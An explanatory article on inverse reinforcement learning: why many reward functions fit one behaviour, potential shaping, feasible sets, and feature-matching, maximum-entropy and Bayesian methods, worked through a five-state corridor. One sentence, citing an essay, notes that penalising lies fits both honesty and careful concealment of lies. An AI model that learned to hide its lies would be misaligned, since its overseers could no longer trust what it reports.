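# Inferring goals from behaviour: sparse and partially specified reward functions in reinforcement learning

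## Reward functions, policies and the inverse problem

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a computer program, learns how to act from a numerical reward it receives after each step. A designer writes the rule that assigns the rewards, called the reward function, and an algorithm searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward over time. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), an observer starts with a record of what a person, animal or machine did and looks for a reward function that would explain it, usually in the hope of learning what the observed agent was trying to achieve.

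Inferring an agent's goal from its behaviour is difficult because many different reward functions explain any one behaviour equally well. Any conclusion about the goal therefore depends on a further assumption. Two common assumptions are that the reward function is sparse, meaning zero almost everywhere, and that the observer already knows part of it.

### Environments, rewards and policies

Reinforcement learning and its inverse both model the world as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions and, for every state s and action a, the probability P(s' | s, a) that s' is the next state. "Markov" means that this probability is assumed to depend only on the current state and action, not on anything that happened before. Many authors also count the reward function as part of the MDP, but it is unknown in the inverse problem, so it helps to treat it separately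 from the environment.

As an example, an agent moves along a corridor of five states, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. The actions are left, stay and right, and they never fail. State 1 has no "left" and state 5 has no "right". The agent collects its reward on arriving in a state, and staying counts as arriving again.

Authors attach rewards to three different things, as Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out. A reward on states, R(s), depends only on where the agent is. A reward on state-action pairs, R(s, a), depends also on what the agent does there, and a reward on transitions, R(s, a, s'), depends on where the action leads as well. The last form looks the most general, but for a fixed environment it adds nothing, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out. One can replace it by its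 average over the possible next states,

R(s, a) = Σ P(s' | s, a) R(s, a, s'), summed over s',

and every policy earns the same expected reward as before. (The average depends on P, so the replacement stops being valid once the environment changes.) In the corridor, a reward of 1 for arriving in state 5 is strictly a reward on transitions, but since moves never fail it is equally a reward of 1 for going right from state 4, 1 for staying in state 5 and 0 for everything else. Restricting rewards to states, by contrast, does cost something: a reward on states cannot favour one action over another when both lead to the same place.

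A policy π is the agent's rule of action: π(a | s) is the probability that it takes action a in state s. To compare policies one needs a way of adding up rewards that arrive at different times. The usual way is a discount factor γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, which gives a reward t steps ahead the weight γ^t. The value function of a policy is the total that the agent can then expect from each starting state:

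V^π(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ], starting in s and following π,

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards it collects on the first step, the second step and onwards.

Suppose γ = 0.9, the reward is 1 for arriving in state 5 and 0 for arriving anywhere else, and the agent always goes right and stays in state 5 once it is there. In state 5 it collects 1 at every step, and 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … comes to 10. From state 4 it collects 1 for the first move and then has the value of state 5 one step away, so the total is 1 + 0.9 × 10, which is again 10. State 3 is one unrewarded step further back and has value 0.9 × 10 = 9. State 2 has 8.1 and state 1 has 7.29. (States 4 and 5 tie only because the reward comes on arrival. If the agent collected it for the state it was leaving, state 4 would be worth 9.)

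### The forward problem

An optimal policy is one that has the highest possible value in every state at once. In a finite MDP at least one always exists, and its value function V* satisfies an equation that the mathematician Richard Bellman introduced in the 1950s:

V*(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s' | s, a) V*(s') ].

In words, the value of a state is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, for whichever action makes this sum largest. The expression in square brackets is the value of the action, written Q*(s, a). An optimal policy takes an action with the highest Q* in each state. In state 4 of the corridor, going right has a Q* of 10, staying has 0.9 × 10 = 9 and going left has 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, so the agent's choice to go right is optimal. The same check shows that its choices in the other four states are optimal too. When two actions tie for the highest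 Q*, there are several optimal policies, and an agent that follows one could have followed another without losing any value.

The forward problem is to find an optimal policy when the environment and the reward function are given. One method is to start from any guess at V*, put it into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, take the result as the next guess, and repeat. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of work in economics and machine learning, Rawat and Rust (2026) explain that this works because each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the guesses converge to a single solution, though slowly when γ is near 1. In the corridor, a guess of 0 for state 5 becomes 1, then 1.9, then 2.71, and approaches 10. Reinforcement learning algorithms reach the same solution by trial and error, often without explicit knowledge of the transition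 probabilities. In chess, for example, the reward function is obvious (1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw), and programs that play against themselves have learned from it to beat every human player.

Real agents seldom look optimal in this strict sense. With no ties, the optimal policy takes one particular action in each state, every time, whereas people in what looks like the same situation do different things. Much of the literature therefore works with a soft-optimal policy, which gives better actions higher probability and leaves some probability for the rest:

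π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/λ) / Σ exp(Q(s, a')/λ), summed over all actions a' available in s.

The number λ > 0 sets how random the agent's choices are. If one action's Q exceeds another's by 1, the agent takes it about 2.7 times as often when λ = 1, and about 22,000 times as often when λ = 0.1. As λ approaches zero, the policy approaches an ordinary optimal one. The Q in this formula accounts for the randomness of the agent's later choices. It satisfies a Bellman equation in which a smoothed maximum, V(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/λ), replaces the usual maximum over actions.

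This looseness can be explained in two ways. Cao and colleagues give the agent a bonus of λ times the entropy of its choice, which measures how evenly the choice is spread over the actions. Economists instead assume that the agent always takes the action that is best for it, but that its reward includes a small random component that it can see and the observer cannot, so its choices look random from outside. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the two explanations give exactly the same policy when their scales are matched. They therefore can't be distinguished from any record of states and actions, which suggests that behaviour alone may reveal little about what produced it.

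### The inverse problem

In the inverse problem, the observer knows the MDP except for its reward function. The observer also has either the agent's policy or a set of trajectories, which are recorded sequences of states and actions. Arora and Doshi define the task as finding the reward function that best explains the given policy or trajectories. Researchers usually call the observed agent the expert or the demonstrator, even when nobody has checked its expertise.

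An observer can estimate an agent's policy from its trajectories by counting how often the agent took each action in each state. Cao and colleagues note that these frequencies converge on the true policy as the record grows, provided every state keeps recurring. Inferring the reward function from the policy is harder, and more data of the same kind doesn't help, because the problem remains even when the observer knows the policy perfectly.

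Researchers in optimal control studied the inverse problem before machine learning researchers did. Bellman and Kalaba (1963), *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, a RAND Corporation memorandum, took an optimal policy as given, looked for the criteria that would lead to it, and solved some simple cases. Kalman (1964), *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, gave a much fuller treatment. It started from a control law, the engineer's term for a policy, and sought all the performance criteria for which that law is optimal. It considered only linear systems with a single control variable, and criteria that are quadratic in the variables. Within those limits, it showed that a stable control law is optimal for some criterion exactly when its feedback does not amplify, at any frequency, the effect of variations in the system's components. Some control laws do not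 meet this condition, so no criterion of this kind makes them optimal.

That result depended heavily on the restriction to quadratic criteria. Obermayer and Muckler (1965), in *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, a report for NASA, remarked that if any criterion is allowed, every control system is optimal under some criterion, even an unstable system. Engineers often described a human operator at a set of controls as optimising something, without being able to say what, and Obermayer and Muckler tried to compute it from published mathematical models of operators. The results were inconclusive. Some of the models did not fit the theory at all, while some trends in the data were consistent with people optimising.

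Machine learning researchers took up the inverse problem after Russell (1998) posed it for reinforcement learning in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. Ng and Russell (2000) presented the first algorithms for it and named two uses in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

The first motivation for inferring reward functions was to discover what a natural system is optimising. Biologists had already modelled foraging bees and singing birds as reinforcement learners, but they had assumed the reward function. A bee may well weigh nectar against the length of the flight and the danger on the way, and nobody knows the weights in advance. Kang gives a human example, in which a researcher watches physicians choose treatments and wants to know how they weigh risk against benefit. Economists have estimated preferences from sequences of choices since the 1980s,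 largely to predict how people would respond to untried policies. Rawat and Rust cite a study of car ownership in Denmark, where taxes on new cars have been high for so long that past variation is of little use in predicting the effect of a cut. The economists inferred car owners' preferences under the existing tax and then calculated what those owners would do under other taxes.

The second use was teaching machines by demonstration. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of driving, which people can demonstrate but would struggle to specify as a reward function because it balances so many considerations. Arora and Doshi describe an early success with a remote-controlled helicopter. IRL recovered an expert pilot's preferences over 24 features of the flight, and reinforcement learning then used them to teach the helicopter advanced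 manoeuvres. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where engineers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

Russell argued, as Arora and Doshi report, for inferring a reward function rather than copying the demonstrator's policy directly, because a reward function carries over better to new circumstances. A small change in the environment can make a copied policy useless, while the reward function still applies and the learner can work out a new policy from it. This is a good argument if the observer has found the right reward function.

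### Six reward functions for the corridor

Suppose the observer knows exactly the policy of the earlier agent, which always goes right and stays in state 5, knows that γ = 0.9, and assumes that the agent is optimal in the strict sense. All of the following reward functions fit. The first five give reward on arrival in a state, and (f) gives reward for the action itself.

| Reward function | Values of states 1 to 5 | What else would be optimal |
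|---|---|---|
| (a) +1 for state 5 | 7.29, 8.1, 9, 10, 10 | nothing |
| (b) −1 for every state except 5 | −2.71, −1.9, −1, 0, 0 | nothing |
| (c) the state's number | 44.39, 47.1, 49, 50, 50 | nothing |
| (d) −1 for state 1 only | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | anything that leaves state 1 at once and never returns |
| (e) 0 everywhere | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | any behaviour at all |
| (f) +1 for whatever the agent does, 0 for any other action | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | nothing |

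Most people would read (a) and (b) as the same goal, getting to state 5 and staying there. Reward function (b) is (a) with 1 subtracted from every reward, which lowers every value by 10 and changes no decision. Reward function (c) reads more like a wish to be as far right as possible. Under (d) the agent wants to be out of state 1, which permits its walk from state 2 to the far end but doesn't explain it. Reward function (e) is the standard degenerate case, in which nothing matters and so any behaviour is optimal, including what the agent did. Reward function (f) merely restates the agent's habit as a preference, and the same could be done for any agent with a fixed habit.

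These differences don't affect what the agent does in this corridor, but they would in another one. If we add a sixth state on the right, an agent with (a) still stops at state 5, while an agent with (c) walks on. An agent with (e) might do anything, and (f) has no entry for the new move. This is why Cao and colleagues argue that a reward function good enough to reproduce behaviour in the current environment may not be good enough to predict it in a changed one.

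Even the right reward function would only be a model of a goal. The observer chooses numbers so that the behaviour maximises their sum, and nothing guarantees that anything inside the agent corresponds to them. A clockwork toy that rolls right until it meets a wall would leave the same record as the corridor agent, and (a) would describe its movements perfectly. As Obermayer and Muckler complained, a reward function also reduces everything that might count as doing well to a single number. Even when the reward function is real and known, as it is for a program that somebody has trained, it can fit more than one goal. The essay *We need a field of Reward Function Design* gives an example. A penalty for lying and a penalty for getting caught lying are the same reward function, because the penalty can only arrive when somebody catches the lie. That reward function therefore fits both honesty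 and careful concealment, which are different goals.

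## Why one behaviour fits many reward functions

The six reward functions for the corridor are a small sample of those that fit. Researchers use the term "feasible set" for all the reward functions under which the observed behaviour is optimal, given a stated model of how the agent chooses. In *Offline Inverse RL*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli credit Metelli and colleagues (2021) with redefining IRL as estimating this whole set, which postpones the choice of a single reward function. In a small environment, one can write the set down exactly.

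### What a strictly optimal policy leaves open

Ng and Russell characterised the feasible set for an agent that always takes a best action. The derivation is short if rewards depend only on the state, and Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, goes through it. Write the rewards of the n states as a column R and their values as a column V. Let P_π be the n × n table whose row for state s holds the probabilities of the next state when the agent follows its policy π, and let P_a be the same table when the agent takes action a everywhere. If the agent collects R(s) for the state it is in, then

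V = R + γP_π V, and so V = (I − γP_π)^(-1) R,

where I is the identity matrix. By a standard result of dynamic programming, a policy is optimal exactly when the agent can't gain by departing from it for a single step. The agent collects R(s) whatever it does in s, so a departure can only pay by leading to better next states. The policy is therefore optimal when P_π V ≥ P_a V in every state, and substituting for V gives

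(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)^(-1) R ≥ 0 for every action a.

In the corridor the reward comes on arrival instead, but the condition turns out the same. (The column (I − γP_π)^(-1) R then holds the total from the moment of arrival, with the reward for arriving included.) Write r₁ to r₅ for the rewards of the five states. For the corridor agent's policy and γ = 0.9, the condition reduces to four inequalities:

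- r₄ ≤ r₅
- r₃ ≤ 0.1r₄ + 0.9r₅
- r₂ ≤ 0.1r₃ + 0.09r₄ + 0.81r₅
- r₁ ≤ 0.1r₂ + 0.09r₃ + 0.081r₄ + 0.729r₅

The weights on each right-hand side add up to 1, so each state's reward must be no higher than a weighted average of the rewards further right. Otherwise the agent would do better to stop in that state. The policy implies no other constraints on the rewards. Reward functions (a) to (e) all satisfy these constraints, and so do many stranger ones. For instance, one can add to (a) a penalty of up to 7.29 for arriving in state 2. The agent would still walk through state 2 from state 1, because reaching state 5 makes up for the penalty.

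Each inequality compares a weighted sum of rewards with zero. Multiplying a feasible reward function by a positive number therefore gives another feasible one, and so does adding two feasible ones. The feasible reward functions thus form a convex cone. Its tip is the zero reward function, (e), which is why (e) fits this policy and every other. The cone is also unbounded. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, point out that the integral for averaging over the feasible set therefore diverges, so one has to restrict the set to a bounded piece first.

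All this assumes that the observer knows what the agent would do in every state. A real record covers only the states the agent visits, so Lazzati and Metelli define the feasible set by conditions on those states alone. Suppose the corridor agent always starts in state 3, so nobody sees it in states 1 and 2. A reward function that gives 1 for arriving in state 5 and 1 for arriving in state 1 now fits, because the two ends are equally far from state 3 and going right is one of two equally good choices.

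### Changes to the reward that preserve optimal policies

Some changes can be made to any reward function without affecting which policies are optimal. Multiplying every reward by a positive number c multiplies the value of every policy by c, so the best policy stays the best. Adding a constant k to every reward, which turns (a) into (b), adds k/(1 − γ) to the value of every policy.

Adding a constant to every reward is harmless only if the process never ends. Suppose a run in the corridor stops when the agent reaches state 5, which earns a reward of 1. If we add 1 to every reward, reaching state 5 is worth 2, but waiting in state 4 forever earns 1 at every step, which is worth 10 after discounting, so the agent will never finish.

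Potential shaping is a much larger family of changes. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) introduced it in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Choose any function Φ of the state, called the potential, and replace the reward for moving from s to s' by

R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

To see why this changes no decision, add up the extra terms along a trajectory s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

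[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) cancels against −γΦ(s₁), γ²Φ(s₂) against −γ²Φ(s₂), and so on, leaving only −Φ(s₀). Every policy's value in a given starting state therefore changes by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Adding a constant k is the special case in which Φ equals −k/(1 − γ) everywhere. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) requires Φ to be zero in any terminal states. This rules out the special case in environments that have them, which is why adding a constant there can produce an agent that never finishes.

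The choice of Φ can change a reward function beyond recognition. Take reward function (a), which pays 1 for arriving in state 5, and use its own value function as the potential, so that Φ is 7.29, 8.1, 9, 10 and 10 in states 1 to 5. In state 3, going right used to earn 0 and now earns 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 9, which is still 0. Staying earns 0.9 × 9 − 9 = −0.9, and going left earns 0.9 × 8.1 − 9 = −1.71. The same sum for the other states gives this table:

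| State | Left | Stay | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | not available | −0.729 | 0 |
| 2 | −1.539 | −0.81 | 0 |
| 3 | −1.71 | −0.9 | 0 |
| 4 | −1.9 | −1 | 0 |
| 5 | −1 | 0 | not available |

Every optimal action earns 0 and every other action earns a negative reward. An agent with these rewards doesn't need to plan ahead, because the action with the best long-run result also has the best immediate reward. Under (a), an agent in state 1 earns nothing until its fourth move, so it has to plan ahead. The two agents behave identically. Cao and colleagues identify this as the fundamental difficulty of IRL, because the observer has to distinguish an action's immediate reward from the rewards the agent expects later, and one policy doesn't contain that information.

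Watching an agent learn, before it has settled on a policy, may not reveal whether it receives the original or the shaped rewards. Many learning algorithms start from a guess at the value of each action and correct it with experience. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora compares a learner that receives shaped rewards with one that receives the original rewards but starts from guesses based on Φ. The two make the same updates throughout, and for a broad class of policies they behave indistinguishably. Behaviour that seems to reflect extra rewards may therefore equally reflect the agent's initial expectations.

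Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. Apart from positive scaling, potential shaping is the only change of this kind that is safe when one knows nothing about the environment, since any other may lead to suboptimal policies somewhere. An observer who studies one known environment faces more ambiguity than that, because a change need only be safe there. For rewards on state-action pairs, the whole feasible set of a strictly optimal agent takes the form

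r(s, a) = ν(s) − γE[ν(s')] − g(s, a),

where E[ν(s')] is the average of ν over the next states that action a may lead to. Here ν is any function of the state, and g is any function that is zero for the action the agent takes and zero or more for the rest. If r is the agent's reward function, one can take ν to be its optimal values and g(s, a) to be the gap between the best action and a. Conversely, for any ν and g of this kind, the immediate reward plus discounted ν comes to ν(s) − g(s, a), which is highest for the action the agent takes and then equals ν(s). So ν solves the Bellman equation and the agent's policy is optimal.

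The corridor has 13 state-action pairs. The formula leaves five values of ν free and requires only that the eight gaps not be negative. Potential shaping changes ν but doesn't change the gaps, while scaling multiplies all the gaps by the same number. Reward function (c), which gives the agent a reward equal to the number of the state it arrives in, can't be obtained from (a) by shaping and scaling, because the gaps have different ratios. In state 4, the gaps for staying and for going left are 1 and 1.9 under (a), but 1 and 2.9 under (c).

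### Soft-optimal agents

An observer can learn more from an agent that makes mistakes than from an optimal one, provided that the agent makes worse mistakes less often. Suppose a soft-optimal agent in state 3 goes right 70 per cent of the time, stays 20 per cent and goes left 10 per cent. With λ = 1, the difference in value between two actions is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Going right is therefore better than staying by log(0.7/0.2), about 1.25, and better than going left by about 1.95. An optimal agent would have gone right every time, and the observer would have learned only that going right is at least as good as the other two actions.

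Taking logarithms in the formula for a soft-optimal policy gives Q(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + V(s), where V is the smoothed maximum of Q. Since Q(s, a) is also the reward plus γE[V(s')], we can solve for the reward. With λ = 1 and ν written for V, the result is

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + ν(s) − γE[ν(s')].

The observer can measure the first term but has no access to ν. Cao and colleagues proved that, for any policy that gives every action some probability, ν can be any function. To check this, we can pick any ν, define r by the formula, and suppose that the agent's values are ν. Then Q(s, a) = log π(a | s) + ν(s), and the smoothed maximum of these over actions is ν(s) plus the logarithm of the sum of the probabilities. That sum is 1, so its logarithm is 0 and the smoothed maximum is ν(s), which means ν satisfies the soft Bellman equation. The equation has only one solution, so ν is the agent's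 value function under r, and π is its policy.

This is the formula for the strictly optimal agent with the gaps filled in: −log π(a | s) has taken the place of g(s, a). What remains is one free number per state. With n states and k actions in each, the reward function consists of nk numbers. The policy supplies n(k − 1) of them, since the probabilities in each state must add up to 1, and n are left over. In the corridor the policy supplies 8 of the 13 numbers. (This takes λ as given. Doubling both λ and every reward leaves the policy unchanged, so the scale of the reward is a convention here as well.)

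Economists had known the result for two decades, since Magnac and Thesmar (2002) proved it for the economic equivalent of the soft-optimal agent. As Kang restates the theorem, two reward functions lead to the same policy in the same environment, with the same discount factor, if and only if they differ by potential shaping. The earlier cancellation argument shows that shaping leaves the policy unchanged. The converse follows from the closed form, because when two reward functions share a policy, the term log π(a | s) drops out of their difference and leaves a difference of two ν's in shaped form. Cao and colleagues rediscovered the theorem in machine learning terms and added that observing the same agent in a sufficiently different second environment can remove this ambiguity.

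Restricting the reward to states can also remove the ambiguity. If r depends only on s, then two candidates can differ only through a ν for which ν(s) − γE[ν(s')] is the same for every action. Kang shows that the reward function is therefore identifiable up to an added constant exactly when only constant ν have this property. The corridor meets this condition because left, stay and right lead to different states, so ν must be equal in neighbouring states and hence everywhere.

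If we add a clock to the corridor, so that day and night alternate at every step whatever the agent does, then a ν that depends only on the clock has the same expected next value for every action, and the condition fails. We can then add any bonus for night and any penalty for day to the reward without changing the policy, because the agent can't change the time of day. Its choices therefore don't reveal whether the time of day affects its reward.

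Restricting rewards to states leaves only one number undetermined for the soft-optimal agent, but it leaves the whole cone defined by the four inequalities for the strictly optimal agent in the same corridor. The assumption that rewards depend only on states may also be false. Five state rewards can't produce every combination of the eight numbers in a soft-optimal policy, so most policies fit no reward function on states. If rewards can depend on both state and action, every policy that gives each action some probability fits some reward function.

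So the gain comes from the assumption about the agent's mistakes, and a slightly different assumption gives a different answer. Lazzati and Metelli also treat an agent that chooses by the same exponential rule but computes its values as though it would act perfectly from the next step onwards. For this agent, log π(a | s) in the closed form becomes log π(a | s) minus the logarithm of the highest action probability in that state. Unless the most likely action has the same probability in every state, the two feasible sets for the corridor have no reward function in common when λ is the same, so at least one of them excludes the true reward function even though both are infinite.

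Recent theory mostly extends these results to larger environments and finite records. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) extend identifiability from finite environments to general ones, including those with continuous positions and speeds, for tasks of fixed length. For reward functions that are weighted sums of known features, they also prove that the squared error in the weights falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of trajectories. This result doesn't contradict the ambiguity, because their measure of error gives little weight to changes in the reward that hardly affect behaviour. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) takes the feasible set as given, selects one member by a least-squares rule, and bounds the error in estimating that member from a finite record. In both cases,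 more data improves the estimate of one particular member of the feasible set but doesn't show which member the agent actually has.

### When the ambiguity is harmless

For some purposes, any reward function in the feasible set will do. Skalse and colleagues give a general test for this. They treat the data as a function f of the agent's reward function; for example, f(R) might be the policy that R leads to. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), no amount of such data can distinguish R₁ from R₂. They treat the intended use as another function g; for example, g(R) might be an optimal policy for a robot that will take over the task. The ambiguity is harmless for that use if f(R₁) = f(R₂) always implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

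The same relation can be used to rank kinds of data by how informative they are about the reward function. If f(R₁) = f(R₂) always implies h(R₁) = h(R₂), then data of kind f is at least as informative as data of kind h. Anything computed from data is therefore at least as ambiguous as the data itself. For example, if the values of all actions are too ambiguous for some purpose, so is the policy that the agent derives from them.

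Skalse and colleagues describe each ambiguity as the set of changes to the reward that leave the data unchanged. Besides potential shaping, they define S'-redistribution, which changes the rewards on individual transitions but keeps the average reward for each action in each state the same. Suppose "right" succeeds only half the time in some state. A reward of 2 for success and 0 for failure then has the same average as a reward of 1 either way, so every policy has the same expected return under both. S'-redistribution can also assign any reward to a transition that can't happen, such as a jump from state 1 to state 5.

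| What the observer has | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| The optimal value of every action | S'-redistribution |
| A soft-optimal policy, with λ known | S'-redistribution and potential shaping |
| A strictly optimal policy | both of these, and the sizes of the gaps between actions |
| A ranking of complete trajectories from one starting state | potential shaping and the scale of the reward, at least |

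In the last row, the evidence is a person's judgement of which of two trajectories is better. Shaping changes the total discounted reward of every complete trajectory from s₀ by −Φ(s₀), so the ranking stays the same. For fragments of n steps, the change is γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀), which depends on where each fragment ends. Rankings of fragments can therefore rule out some potentials that rankings of complete trajectories can't.

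An observer who only wants to compare policies in the environment where the agent acted needs no data beyond the agent's soft-optimal policy. van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, proved this by setting ν to zero in the closed form, so that the logarithm of the policy becomes the reward function. This reward need not be what the agent cares about, but it gives the right difference in value between any two policies, because the unknown part of the reward shifts both values equally. It also predicts what the agent will do after someone removes options, for example when a hospital restricts the treatments its physicians may choose. The guarantee holds only if the discount factor and the transition probabilities stay the same.

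To see why, suppose someone installs a lift in the corridor, so that "stay" in state 3 carries the agent straight to state 5. An agent with reward function (a) takes the lift, because it is worth 10 and walking is worth 9. An agent with the shaped table ignores it, because the table gives a reward of −0.9 for "stay" in state 3 and 0 for going right. These two reward functions were interchangeable before the change. If we had kept the shaped rewards attached to transitions, the ride from 3 to 5 would have a reward of 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 1 and the agent would take it. But we would need to know the reward for that transition, and the old behaviour gives no information about it because the transition was impossible in the old corridor.

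Finding out what the agent was trying to achieve is an even more demanding use. An observer using reward function (a) would say that the agent wants to be in state 5, while one using the shaped version would say that it dislikes leaving a route. A strictly optimal agent would behave the same under both functions, and so would a soft-optimal one, but (a) is zero for 11 of the 13 state-action pairs and the shaped version for only 5. An observer therefore can't tell from the policy whether the reward function is sparse, and one who reports a sparse function has assumed the sparsity.

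## How inference methods choose among the reward functions that fit

Many reward functions fit the behaviour, so every IRL algorithm contains some rule for choosing among them. Lazzati and Metelli sort these rules by how they deal with the risk of choosing wrongly. Some methods pick an arbitrary reward function that fits, without knowing whether it is the agent's. Cautious methods choose the behaviour with the smallest worst-case loss across all the reward functions that fit, and others use an average. The rule often depends on what seems like a technical detail, such as a starting guess or a limit on the size of the rewards.

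### Feature matching

Abbeel and Ng wanted a machine to perform a task as well as its demonstrator, and they found a way to guarantee this without finding the demonstrator's reward function. A designer first picks some features of a state, each a number from 0 to 1. For driving, one feature might record whether the car has just hit another car, and another whether it is in the middle lane. The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of the features, R(s) = w · φ(s), where φ(s) lists the features of s and w lists the unknown weights. The value of a policy is then w · μ(π), where

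μ(π) = E[ φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + … ].

The entries of μ(π) are the policy's feature expectations, the discounted amounts of each feature that it collects. Two policies with the same feature expectations have the same value, whatever the weights are. If the sizes of the weights add up to at most 1, two policies whose feature expectations are within a distance ε of each other have values that differ by at most ε.

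So the learner only has to match the demonstrator's feature expectations, which it can estimate from the record. It starts with an arbitrary policy. In each round it finds the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, then uses reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights. It stops when the margin falls to ε. The result is a list of policies. A person can pick one, or the program can draw one at random at the start of each run, with probabilities chosen to match the demonstrator's feature expectations on average. A simpler version, the projection method, skips the search for the widest margin and sets the weights to the demonstrator's feature expectations minus the closest approximation to them so far.

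In the corridor, let each state have one feature, equal to 1 on arrival there, and let the agent start in state 1. It moves through states 2, 3 and 4 to state 5 and stays there, so its feature expectations are 0, 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 7.29. Suppose the learner's first guess is a policy that stays in state 1 forever, which has feature expectations of 10, 0, 0, 0 and 0. Subtracting these from the agent's gives the first weights, −10, 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 7.29. The best policy for these weights is to go right and stay in state 5, which matches the observed agent, so the method stops. If the first guess had been to step into state 2 and stay there, the weights would have been 0, −9, 0.9, 0.81 and 7.29. Read as preferences, the first set describes an agent that strongly dislikes state 1, and the second an agent that strongly dislikes state 2 and is indifferent to state 1. Both sets reproduce the observed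 behaviour, and they differ only because the learner started from a different guess.

Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes these weights as a classifier that separates the demonstrator from the policies the learner has tried. "Classifier" is a better description than "reward function", and Abbeel and Ng say that their guarantee doesn't depend on recovering the true weights.

In tests, the method copied demonstrated behaviour well. On a grid of 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 square regions of which about one in ten carried a reward, it needed far fewer demonstrations than methods that copy actions directly. It needed fewer still when it was told which regions had non-zero rewards. In a driving simulator, one author drove for two minutes in each of five styles, including hitting as many cars as possible, and the learned policies reproduced every style. The reward weights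 mostly looked sensible too (collisions got a positive weight in the style that sought them), though the theory does not guarantee this.

### Maximum entropy

When the demonstrator makes mistakes, there may be no single optimal policy that matches its feature expectations, while many different mixtures of policies do. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a way to choose between them. Of all the probability distributions over paths that match the observed feature counts, they take the one with the highest entropy, which is the one that spreads its probability as evenly as the matching allows. If actions never fail, this distribution is

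P(path) = exp(θ · f) / Z,

where f counts the features along the path, θ holds the reward weights, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Paths with equal total reward are equally likely, and a path with 1 more unit of reward is about 2.7 times as likely. A soft-optimal agent with λ = 1 and no discounting produces the same distribution. If we multiply its choice probabilities along a path, the values of the intermediate states cancel, as the potentials did in shaping, and only the total reward and a constant remain.

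To fit the weights, the program looks for the θ that makes the recorded paths most probable. The gradient, which gives the direction in which to change θ, is simple:

observed feature counts − feature counts expected under the current θ.

The program computes how an agent with the current weights would behave, compares that agent's feature counts with those in the recorded behaviour, and raises the weight of any feature that the observed agent collects more of. The fit is best when the two sets of counts match, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee of equal performance also applies here.

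Suppose the record is a single path of two moves, from state 3 to 4 to 5. With all weights at zero, the nine possible two-move paths from state 3 are equally likely, and the expected numbers of arrivals in states 1 to 5 are 1/9, 5/9, 6/9, 5/9 and 1/9. The observed numbers are 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1. The first update therefore changes the five weights in proportion to −1, −5, −6, 4 and 8. State 4 gets a positive reward only because the agent passed through it on the way to state 5. The updates also never end, because no finite weights give the recorded path a probability of 1, so the designer has to stop the program or penalise large weights.

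The entropy principle determines which behaviour to predict, but more than one reward function may lead to that prediction. If every state-action pair has its own feature, all the shaped versions of a reward function give a soft-optimal agent the same choice probabilities, so the starting point of the search determines which one the program returns. When the data can't distinguish between reward functions, the result therefore depends largely on the designer's choice of features.

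Ziebart and colleagues developed the method to model taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They recorded over 100,000 miles of driving by 25 drivers and described every route by 22 features, such as the miles on each type of road and the number of left turns. Given the start and the destination, the model's most likely route shared 78.8 per cent of its distance with the driver's route, averaged over 7,403 test trips. The fastest route shared 72.4 per cent. This is good evidence that the weights predict routes in Pittsburgh, but weaker evidence of what the drivers cared about, since other weights might have predicted the routes equally well.

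### Bayesian inference

Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, return a probability for every reward function instead of a single answer. They start from a prior, which says how probable each reward function R is before anyone has seen the agent act, and update it with each recorded choice:

P(R | record) ∝ P(R) × product over the record of exp(αQ*(s, a)) / Σ exp(αQ*(s, a')).

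The number α represents confidence in the agent's ability to choose well. This rule describes the agent from the previous section that makes mistakes now but evaluates its actions as if it will make none later.

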